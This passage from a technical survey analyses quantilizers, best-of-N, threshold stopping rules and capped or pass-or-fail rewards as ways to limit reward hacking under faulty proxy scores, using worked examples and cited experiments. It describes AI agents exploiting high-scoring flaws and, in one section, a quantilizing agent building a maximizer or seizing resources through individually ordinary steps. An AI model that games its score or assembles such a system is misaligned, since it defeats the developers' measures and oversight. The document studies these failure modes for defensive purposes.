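| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

An ideal quantilizer, choosing evenly among the corrupt tile and the goals, would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The agents came close with two or four goals, but did far worse with one goal and a high threshold, perhaps because they had not reliably learned the value of the only goal tile. With several goals, results varied between runs by a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.45, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there.

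In most real tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues define a general version of the quantilizer that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. Its guarantee is often weak. It also requires an estimate of the value of every fixed policy, so they offer it for theoretical purposes only. They are more hopeful about the boat-racing game in which an agent circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a wide range of winning policies.

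### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers a single decision and can fail badly if the agent quantilizes each decision in a series separately. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. A 0.5-quantilizer makes either choice at most twice as likely as the coin does. Over 20 minutes, however, it can make a particular sequence of trades 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If one rare sequence would crash the market, the agent may cause the crash almost every time, even though no single trade is unusual.

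If total harm is the sum of the harm from each trade, the original bound still holds, and total expected harm is at most twice the base level. To rely on this bound, designers would have to be sure that no harm came from combinations of actions, and the trading example shows how easily that could be false.

They could instead quantilize complete plans, which restores the bound for every kind of harm but gives up most of the improvement. For 100 independent decisions with normally distributed scores, quantilizing each one at q = 0.1 raises the total by about 175 times the standard deviation of a single score. Quantilizing the whole plan at the same q raises the total by only about 17.5 times that standard deviation, because the total's standard deviation is only ten times that of a single score.

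Quantilal control is a compromise between the two. It applies to a system with a finite number of states in which an unknown penalty attaches to each state, and the designer assumes only that the penalty averages at most 1 under a reference policy. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

average reward − η × (largest increase in time spent in any state).

The increase is the time the new policy spends in a state divided by the time the reference policy spends there, with later steps counting for less. The weight η corresponds to k, the proxy's average overstatement under the reference policy. For a single decision, the formula reduces to choosing the best q, which is 0.5 in the invented case when η = 0.6.

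Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy generally has to randomize. But if the importance of future rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the agent can still decide from its current state alone. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time. Planning with this kind of caution is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

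The method still assumes that the harm of each state can be counted separately. To cover harm from a sequence of trades, each state would have to include the whole record of trades so far. Twenty minutes of trading can produce about a million different records, and an hour can produce more than 10¹⁸, so a running time polynomial in the number of states would be little help.

### Ordinary behaviour as the safety standard

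Every version of the guarantee is relative to a base distribution. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, says that designers need a base distribution they could sample from many times without getting a bad output. The number of times depends on q. If q is 0.01, it takes about 100 draws on average to get one from the top 1%. If a fraction p of the base distribution is disastrous, the quantilizer's chance of disaster can be as high as p/q, so p has to be far smaller than q. In the invented case, p is 0.01, which rules out a q of 0.01 and makes 0.1 a poor choice.

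A good base distribution can make a large difference. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, an agent that picked evenly among states scoring at least 0.7 caused a train crash a third of the time. If human operators cause a crash once in a million departures, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour would cause one at most once in 100,000 departures. Both agents pick at random among high-scoring states, and the second is safer only because the operators it is based on rarely cause crashes.

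Nobody has an explicit formula for normal human behaviour. An obvious substitute is a generative model, such as a language model trained to predict human text, which developers can sample from as often as they like. The bound on expected harm is then relative to the model's behaviour, not the human behaviour it imitates. Suppose people produce some harmful output once in a million times and the model does so once in 10,000. Ordinary tests of how well the model imitates people would hardly detect such a rare error, but a 0.01-quantilizer's selection for high scores could make the output a hundred times more frequent, or once in a hundred. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where researchers have discussed much of this work, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

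The bound gives little protection against harms that are common in ordinary behaviour, such as exaggerating, cutting corners and driving too fast. If a dishonest shortcut raises the score and people take it 10% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer might take it every time. The score therefore has to penalize common faults, while the base distribution guards against rare ones. This split fits Carey's assumption that a teacher must either state a requirement or demonstrate it.

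MIRI mentions a related difficulty, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of unnoticed good in the long run and the other half do 100 units of unnoticed harm. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks safe. A 0.5-quantilizer might select only the harmful half and average −100. Expected harm would double from 50 to 100, as the bound allows, but there would no longer be any benefits to offset it. MIRI reports a response from Taylor's paper, which is to require low impact only within a chosen domain. This may preserve more of the benefits of maximizing, but designers would have to know which domain the danger lies in.

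Critics have also argued that a quantilizer with a very small q is effectively a full optimizer. Suppose the base distribution assigns a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ to any plan that can be described in n bits. A quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ must then do about as well as the best n-bit plan, or better, because that plan alone has a probability of about q or more. Conversely, an optimizer limited to n bits of output could use them to pick from a long numbered list of random samples from the base distribution. About one sample in 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so n bits are roughly enough to name one. A q of one in a million therefore corresponds to an optimizer with about 20 bits of output. The critics conclude that if limiting an AI's output to a few bits isn't a satisfactory way to control it, quantilizing isn't either.

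A small q does allow a great deal of optimization, but the argument is weaker as an objection to quantilizing in general. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with about 3.3 bits, which can choose among only about ten plans. The equivalence also concerns how well the two agents score and assumes a base distribution that favours short descriptions. A distribution based on human behaviour could make a short, dangerous plan extremely unlikely, and the bound on harm would still apply.

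### Handing the task to a maximizer

A satisficer might build a maximizer to reach its required score. MIRI replies that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even if it may be a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer won't often build a maximizer, however well that action scores, unless it is common enough in the base distribution. If people in the agent's position would build one once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to seizing resources, or to lowering the number of cancer deaths by making people die of something else.

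This answer limits how often the quantilizer builds a maximizer but doesn't give it a reason not to. A maximizer would be very good at raising the proxy score, so the plan to build one would rank near the top and probably become more likely by the full factor of 1/q. The answer therefore works only if the plan is rare in the base distribution. It isn't rare for an agent that imitates machine-learning engineers, because training a system to maximize a score is part of their ordinary work. An agent that quantilizes one step at a time could also assemble a maximizer from individually normal steps, such as renting a server, downloading a model and starting a training run.

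## Keeping the best of N outputs or taking the first acceptable one

Agents that act over many steps are hard to compare because small choices can combine into something harmful. Selecting one answer to one prompt is simpler, and best-of-N and a threshold rule can then use the same reference policy and proxy score. The threshold rule draws outputs one at a time and takes the first to reach a set score.

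### How far best-of-N moves a policy

If no two outputs have the same score, we can rank each output by the share u of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. All N draws rank below u with probability u^N, so the rank of the highest-scoring draw has density N·u^(N−1). Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) base their analysis of best-of-N on this density in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and the usual formulas follow from it.

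The win rate is the probability that the best of N outputs scores higher than one more output drawn from the reference policy. Each of the N + 1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the win rate is N/(N + 1), which is 91% for ten draws and 99% for 99. This calculation doesn't depend on the outputs' true value, so a judge that uses the same score as the selection will report these win rates even if the score is random noise.

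The KL divergence is the winner's average of ln(N·u^(N−1)). The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, which gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

When outputs can tie, this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, drawing on earlier work. For ten draws in the invented case with four kinds of output, the formula gives 1.40 nats, while the true divergence is 1.17 nats.

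A stricter limit is that best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Best-of-N can return an output only if that output appears among the N draws, and by the union bound, the chance of that is at most N times the output's chance of appearing on a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/N satisfies the same limit, so its guarantee about harm carries over to best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q.

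Under this limit, best-of-N beats the reference policy less often than a quantilizer does. A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws evenly from the top tenth of outputs, wins 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. The order reverses if both have the same KL divergence, because a quantilizer with the divergence of best-of-10 has a q of about 0.25 and wins only 88% of the time. Best-of-N is therefore better for a developer who needs to limit KL divergence, and quantilizing is better for one who wants to limit the worst case.

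### Why a threshold amounts to quantilizing

Let p be the pass rate, the share of the reference policy's outputs that reach the set level. To return a passing output y on draw number k, the rule must first reject k − 1 outputs, so this happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · π₀(y). Adding up over every k gives

π(y) = π₀(y)/p

for each output that passes and zero for the rest. This is exactly the distribution of a p-quantilizer. A level that half of all outputs reach gives a 0.5-quantilizer, and one that a tenth reach gives a 0.1-quantilizer.

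The threshold rule needs 1/p draws on average, where p is the pass rate, and it can multiply any output's probability by at most 1/p. If the pass rate is 1/N, both it and best-of-N use N draws on average, and neither can multiply any output's probability by more than N. The threshold rule still selects more strongly. It always returns an output from the top 1/N, whereas best-of-N returns a lower-ranked one when none of its N draws falls in the top 1/N. For any rank u, best-of-N returns an output ranked below u with probability u^N. The threshold rule does so with probability max(0, 1 − N(1 − u)), which is never larger than u^N.

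If outputs with higher scores are better on average at every level, taking the first output that meets a threshold gives more true value than keeping the best of N for the same number of draws. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) proves a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong, under assumptions it describes as weak. But if the highest-scoring outputs are bad, selecting more strongly for high scores does more harm. A threshold is safer than keeping the best of N only if the developer sets it low enough that sampling stops early.

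Fixing the level also doesn't fix q, because the pass rate p depends on the prompt. Half of all answers may reach a given level on one prompt and only 0.1% on another. On the second prompt, the rule can make an exploit a thousand times as likely as in a single draw. Developers can limit this by allowing at most M draws and returning nothing if none passes. Each output then becomes at most M or 1/p times as likely, whichever is smaller.

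### One exploit in two places

Wahi gives the chance that best-of-N returns a given kind of output as F^N minus the same quantity for the next-lower-scoring kind, where F is the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than the given kind. In the invented case, the chance of an exploit in ten draws is 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%, just under the limit of 10%. The table gives the average true value of each rule. The last column shows the same case with the exploit's score lowered from 10 to 6, which puts it between an acceptable output and an excellent one.

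| Rule | Average draws | True value if the exploit scores 10 | True value if the exploit scores 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Best of 2 | 2 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Best of 3 | 3 | 3.72 | 4.01 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.41 | 4.59 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | −28.8 | 8.00 |
| First to score 5 or more | 2 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| First to score 8 or more | 10 (11 if the exploit scores 6) | 2.20 | 8.00 |

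When the exploit has the highest score, best-of-N peaks at three draws and does worse than the reference policy from six draws on. Taking the first output that scores 5 or more avoids this decline, because the search stops after two draws on average however many the developer allows. When the exploit's score is in the middle, best-of-N overtakes this rule at nine draws and keeps improving, because an excellent output outscores the exploit whenever both appear in the batch. A threshold of 5 still lets the exploit through one time in fifty.

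The threshold of 8 does better than best-of-10 in both columns, as expected when the two use about the same number of draws and the score is mostly right. The advantage disappears at a hundred draws. If the exploit scores 10, a developer who waited for a score of 10 would use a hundred draws on average and always get −50, compared with −28.8 for best-of-100. So the choice between a contest and a threshold matters less than where the score's errors lie. A contest is vulnerable to errors at the very top, while a threshold is vulnerable to every error above its level but gives the worst ones no extra weight.

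Wahi reaches a similar conclusion with five possible outputs and two faulty scores. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the first score, which overrates two rare outputs, best-of-N raises the average to 0.68 at eight draws, but more draws lower it towards 0.10. The second score overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and best-of-N lowers the average from the start. A threshold helps with the first score, where accepting the top three outputs gives 0.79. With the second, every threshold that admits the good outputs also admits the common worthless one, so even the best threshold barely improves on no selection.

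### Checking answers one at a time

Programmers already use the threshold rule whenever they have a model rewrite code until it passes the tests. Dorner and colleagues analyse this with two rates. If a model is right with probability π, and the check passes a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, the first answer to pass is right with probability

Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and we keep the first output that passes a check. If the check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, accuracy rises to 63%, with 2.6 draws on average. A stricter check that passes 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 77%, with 6.5 draws. As the score required to pass rises further, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on how well the highest scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows.

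Developers can't infer that limit from early results. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy observed up to some number of draws is usually consistent both with a score that will never do better and with one that will eventually be right every time. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, two checkers gave the same accuracy at first but different accuracies after more draws. The threshold rule also has practical drawbacks, because a developer can control the number of draws only indirectly, by setting the threshold, and can't easily run them in parallel.

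Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that the threshold rule can also give worse results with more draws. They had models write 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks. They accepted a solution if it passed the original tests, and counted it as correct if it passed a much larger set. A correct solution earned 1 point, an accepted but faulty one lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding nothing earned 0. Even when the cost of computing was ignored, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. For some weak models, when the penalty for errors was high, it was zero.

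This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, so extra attempts go to hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing solutions are faulty. A harder version of the invented case shows the same effect. Suppose honest outputs reach the level only once in a thousand draws, while exploits still appear once in a hundred. Ten in eleven passing outputs are then exploits. Raising the limit from 10 draws to 100 raises the chance of returning an exploit from about 10% to 61%, hardly better than best-of-100. A satisficing rule that may search indefinitely therefore loses much of its protection against exploits, and it must be able to return nothing.

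Stroebl and colleagues also found that the passing solutions of weaker models were more often faulty, so some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the fraction of faulty solutions that pass and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because strong models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the check's accuracy again.

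Iyengar compares the two framings on real answers, and each does better on one of two tests. On competition mathematics problems, keeping the answer with the highest combined score from many automated checkers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing at random among answers that AI judges accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for relying on a single judge's verdict. The contest and the threshold used different checkers, so the gaps reflect the quality of the checkers as well as the rule. The results still fit the theory that a contest depends on accuracy at the top of the scale, while a threshold depends on average accuracy above the cutoff.

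Iyengar found that asking several judges can raise that average if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. On those questions, a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and left final accuracy almost unchanged. On the science questions, the same vote raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points at 64 draws.

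A threshold can also reject good work. When a software agent had only one attempt per task, filtering out patches that a model rated below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Stricter filters became worthwhile when the agent had more attempts. In simulations with real programming data, stopping at the first accepted solution succeeded as often as generating a fixed batch and used 5–25% less compute.

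### When another draw is worth its cost

Simon's house seller needed an acceptable price, and economists have a method for finding one when waiting is costly. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply it to language models. They treat each draw as opening a box that has a cost c and contains an unknown reward, a setting known as Pandora's box. The developer wants the highest reward found, minus the total cost. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best policy is to stop at the first reward v that reaches the level τ, where

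average of max(v − τ, 0) = c.

At this threshold, the expected gain in score from one more draw equals the deduction for making it. So when each draw carries a deduction, a developer who wants to maximize net score should satisfice, taking the first output that meets the threshold.

That doesn't make it safe, because the best threshold, τ, rises as draws get cheaper. In the original invented case, if each draw deducts 1 point from the score, τ is 3.64, so the search stops at the first output scoring 5 or more and gets a true value of 4.44. With a deduction of 0.1, τ is 7.2 and the true value falls to 2.20. With a deduction of 0.01, τ is 9 and the search continues until it finds the exploit. A developer who trusts the score completely and bases the threshold on the price of computing will reach the same bad output as a pure maximizer once computing is cheap enough.

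In practice the developer doesn't know the distribution, so the algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues estimates τ from the draws so far. It deliberately sets the estimate high and stops when the best reward exceeds it. Because typical rewards differ greatly between prompts, the algorithm measures each reward against the 99th percentile for its prompt. On two sets of chat prompts, the method matched the rewards of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer draws. These rewards are proxy scores, so matching them doesn't show whether the answers were as good.

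### Finding the peak before passing it

If increasing N in best-of-N first improves outputs and then worsens them, a developer could look for the best N and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem and a tuning method for this. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as N grows. For any bounded true reward, it rules out more than one turning point.

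That claim is too broad. Suppose true value is 1 for outputs that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Average true value is then 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for three, 0.07 for thirty and 0.99 for five thousand, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if true value itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the invented example with the exploit at the top.

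The tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, perhaps from an expensive judge. It converts the scores to ranks and finds the N at which a slight increase in N would not change the average true reward. For the invented case this gives about 2.7, which rounds to the correct answer of three. If the average true reward has several turning points, HedgeTune may find a minor peak and miss a higher one at a much larger N.

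Khalaf and colleagues also vary how strongly selection favors high scores. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. Best-of-Poisson keeps the highest-scoring output but draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. At the same average rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible, so it approximates the result of training under a KL penalty without doing the training. It is still open to the exploit, and in the invented case it gives 3.52 with an average of three draws and 1.36 with ten, slightly less than ordinary best-of-N.

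One experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the highest-scoring ones. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned setting did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws on. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. When some amount of selection improved the answers, tuning found the best amount. For some of the proxies, any selection made the answers worse, so the best choice was the reference policy. Tuning requires a trustworthy measure of true value for at least a sample of outputs, and a developer who has one can use it just as well to set a good threshold for accepting an output.

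### Distrusting high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what is possible when the developer knows only how large the score's error is on average. They write ε for the root-mean-square error under the reference policy and compare each method with some better policy π*. The comparison depends on coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the outputs that π* would choose:

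C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y), over outputs y drawn from π*.

If π* picks evenly from the best 1% of outputs, C is 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

C/N + √N · ε.

The first term is the risk that none of the N draws is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss caused by errors in the score. It follows from the limit derived above, because a policy that makes no output more than N times as likely can raise the average size of the error to at most √N · ε. With an ε of 0.01, this term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at ten thousand draws. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

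If the reward model's error becomes a thousand times smaller, the guarantee for best-of-N improves only a hundredfold, while the guarantee for the best possible method improves a thousandfold. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible method only if no output is much more likely under π* than under the reference policy. This is a far stricter condition than a low C, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities over outputs from π*. An output that π* gives once in a thousand times and the reference policy gives once in a million times adds only 1 to C, even though it is a thousand times more likely under π*.

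Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, returns each output with probability

π₀(y) · max(0, score − λ)/β.

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm never returns an output that scores below λ, and above λ an output's chances rise linearly with its score. To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws outputs one at a time, accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, and returns the first it accepts. It therefore searches for an acceptable output, and is more likely to accept one with a higher score.

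Once there are enough draws to follow this distribution closely, more draws make no difference. With β = 1 in the invented case, λ is 3.64 and the average true value stays at 2.68. A β that is too small still gives poor results, with an average of −8.2 at β = 0.1. The best β gives 3.47, less than best-of-3 and much less than the threshold of 5. The method's strength is its guarantee, which is within a constant factor of the best possible if β suits the coverage and the error. A developer usually knows neither, but can tune β without a larger batch undoing the tuning.

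Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this approach too conservative because it holds back every unusual output, whether or not its score is wrong. They keep the contest but lower the scores that look unreliable. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. When it predicts badly, the output is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the prediction error. They then keep the output with the highest adjusted score. In the invented case, a four-point penalty would lower the exploit's score from 10 to 6, and the result would approach 8 with more draws instead of getting worse with every draw after the third.

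An experiment tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model. The predictor was trained only on answers to grade-school mathematics problems, so its training data did not cover the other two tests. Each entry in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

| What selects the answer | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Hard reasoning tasks |
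|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test. But on the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so the reward model did more harm than good there. Staying close to the answers the model ordinarily gives, as a quantilizer does, protected accuracy. Like a quantilizer, though, this doesn't protect against a flaw that is common in ordinary answers, such as the one in Wahi's second score, because answers with that flaw look typical and keep their high scores.

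## Putting the threshold into the reward

A rule that draws answers until one passes leaves the model unchanged, so the developer needs extra draws on every prompt. The developer can instead train the model on a reward that stops rising once an output is good enough. The trained model then gives acceptable outputs in a single draw, and pushing the score higher during training adds little or no reward.

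### Capped, pass-or-fail and constrained rewards

Write r for an output's proxy score. A capped reward is

min(r, c),

which rises with the score up to c and is flat above it. A saturating reward levels off gradually, usually by way of the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

B · σ(r − m).

The smooth reward rises fastest at a score of m and approaches B at high scores. A pass-or-fail reward is B if r ≥ m and zero otherwise, so it is flat on either side of m.

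Developers with several scores can also maximize one and set minimum levels for the rest. With two scores, they maximize

average r₁ − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average r₂ ≥ b.

The best policy under a KL penalty with weight λ multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/λ) and renormalizes, so outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If the reward is pass-or-fail, the probability of every failing output goes to zero as λ approaches zero, while the passing outputs keep their original proportions. Sampling from the reference policy until an output passes gives the same distribution.

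The table shows the results of applying these rewards to the invented case with four kinds of output. The second-to-last column compares the rewards at the same average proxy score, 5.64, and the last column shows what happens as the penalty disappears.

| Reward | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Exploit | True value at equal proxy score | True value as λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 1.64 | −50 |
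| Saturating, m = 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 3.23 | −50 |
| Capped at 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Pass-or-fail at 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

A cap at 5 gives the same results as the pass-or-fail reward here. A saturating reward shrinks the exploit's lead over an excellent output but never removes it, so enough pressure still produces only exploits. A cap removes the lead only if it is set low enough. With a cap at 8, one output in ten is still an exploit.

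### Rewards that rise fast and level off

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The researchers found low scores relatively safe to optimize and high scores more open to exploitation. Bounded rewards also stabilize PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make that prediction harder.

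Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives each output a reward of σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the judge prefers the new answer to the old one. If this reward is averaged over old answers and combined with a KL penalty, PAR has the same objective as Azar and colleagues' training against a fixed opponent. PAR can therefore be described both as a reward that levels off at high scores and as a contest against a weak opponent.

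The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model and had a separate language model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score but increased the win rate. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. They then compared PAR with other methods after one pass through the data.

| Reward | Length-corrected win rate | Average answer length |
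|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed completely, although it looks like a cap on the reward. This is probably because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores and training keeps rewarding higher scores. In a second pass through the data, the win rates for rescaling and weight averaging declined, while PAR's remained steady.

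Fu and colleagues report that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. They say its main benefit is that it limits the later decline, which gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped score, while PAR finished near 62%. On a Qwen model, the unshaped score finished slightly ahead, at about 84% to PAR's 81%.

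They attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also contribute, because it magnifies the small differences that remain when the reward saturates. An output that scores 0.01 above seven tied outputs gets the same advantage as one that scores ten points above them. A developer who bounds the reward therefore has to check whether the training algorithm undoes the bound's effect.

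### The best reward within a fixed range

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which reward function a developer should give a model that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. The developer knows the user's utility u(y) for each output y and may choose any reward between 0 and B. They prove that the best choice is a threshold reward, which gives B to every output with utility above m and 0 to every output with utility below m, where m is the resulting policy's average utility. Outputs with utility exactly m may get any reward between 0 and B.

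The proof looks at what happens when the developer slightly raises the reward for one output. That output becomes more likely and all the others become less likely in proportion. The average utility changes at the rate

π(y) · (u(y) − average utility) / λ,

which is positive if the output is better than the policy's average and negative if it is worse. The developer should therefore keep raising the reward for every better-than-average output until it reaches B, and keep lowering the reward for every worse one until it reaches zero.

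The average depends on the threshold, so the developer has to find a threshold equal to the average it produces. For a trial threshold, the developer draws outputs from the reference policy, gives each passing output a weight of e^(B/λ) and each failing one a weight of 1, and computes the weighted average utility. If that average is above the trial threshold, the developer raises the threshold, and if it is below, lowers it. Exactly one threshold matches, and the developer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. Wang and colleagues used ten samples per prompt.

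They illustrate the benefit with a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. These answers have utilities of 1 and 2 for the user. With λ = 1 and the utilities as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, it gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average utility rises to 1.69.

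But dividing λ by three and leaving the rewards alone produces the same policy, so the example shows that the pressure was too weak, not that a threshold is better. For a given KL divergence, using the utilities themselves as rewards, with a suitable λ, gives the highest average utility possible. Wang and colleagues reply that their method sets the pressure separately for each prompt, which a single λ cannot do. In the theorem, thresholds have an advantage because the reward's range is limited.

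That limit is also useful for safety. If the policy is the exact optimum, a reward between 0 and B can make no output more than e^(B/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. When B is twice λ, that factor is about 7.4. The quantilizer has a similar limit, and both limits lead to an all-or-nothing rule because they restrict how much each output's probability can change.

The protection is much weaker in the decoding methods that Wang and colleagues tested, which apply the reward at every token. For these methods, the bound on KL divergence is B/λ times the number of tokens. With B = 10 and λ = 2, the bound for a 128-token answer is 640 nats, far more than the 10 nats from choosing the best of 60,000 answers.

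### If the known utility is a faulty score

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the user's utility. In practice the developer has a reward model, so the theorem alone does not show that a threshold reward is robust to a wrong score. The invented case, with the proxy score treated as the utility, shows what can happen as the developer increases B/λ.

| B/λ | Outputs that earn the reward | Average true value |
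|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.54 | Acceptable, excellent, exploit | Rises from 3.22 to 4.01 |
| 1.55 to 5.34 | Excellent, exploit | Falls from 2.95 to 2.25 |
| Above 5.35 | Exploit only | Starts at −33 and approaches −50 |

The average proxy score rises throughout, raising the threshold until only the exploit passes. A pass-or-fail reward with the threshold fixed at 5 would have kept true value rising towards 4.44. Selten's rule for raising aspiration levels has the same result, as does a stopping rule once each further draw takes few resources.

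Even so, the threshold form does better than the raw score at moderate pressure. At an average proxy score of 7.48, the optimal threshold reward has a true value of 2.4, compared with 2.8 for the quantilizer and −6.1 for maximizing the score under a KL penalty.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a steep sigmoid centred on m as a soft version of the threshold. The hard version worked when B was small, but with a large B it pulled the model too far from its usual behaviour. The soft version had the highest average score in all six combinations of model, dataset and decoding method. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those from the unshaped score in 59% to 75% of comparisons. These rates count ties as successes, so two equally good models would both exceed 50%.

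They also tested the method with unreliable scores. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward lowered the threshold version's average score from 3.33 to 3.31 and the unshaped reward's from 3.23 to 3.14. Independent noise is the easiest kind of error to tolerate. In a harder test, one reward model guided the model and another scored its answers. The threshold version still beat the unshaped reward in all three pairings, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06 points. In the pairing with the smallest gain, the two reward models disagreed on about 40% of answer pairs. This is encouraging evidence that the gains do not depend on one scorer's quirks, but the test did not increase the optimization pressure to see when the gains would reverse.

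### One goal to maximize and a floor for the rest

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* enforces minimum levels while the model writes, such as the harmlessness score of −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, that the researchers chose with GPT-4's help. Their method, SITAlign, considers ten likely next tokens at each step. For each one, it samples continuations to estimate the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores. It then chooses a token with probability proportional to

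π₀(token) · e^((helpfulness + μ · harmlessness)/β),

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The multiplier μ is zero when the harmlessness requirement is already met and positive when it would otherwise fail. The constraint thus works like a weighted sum whose weight adjusts automatically. Finding the exact weight for every token would take too long, so the researchers use a quadratic approximation.

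*IR³* (2026) proposes a similar multiplier for training. It separates a learned reward into a clean part and a part that reflects reward hacking, then sets a ceiling on the average of the hacking part. The penalty grows when the average exceeds the ceiling and shrinks otherwise.

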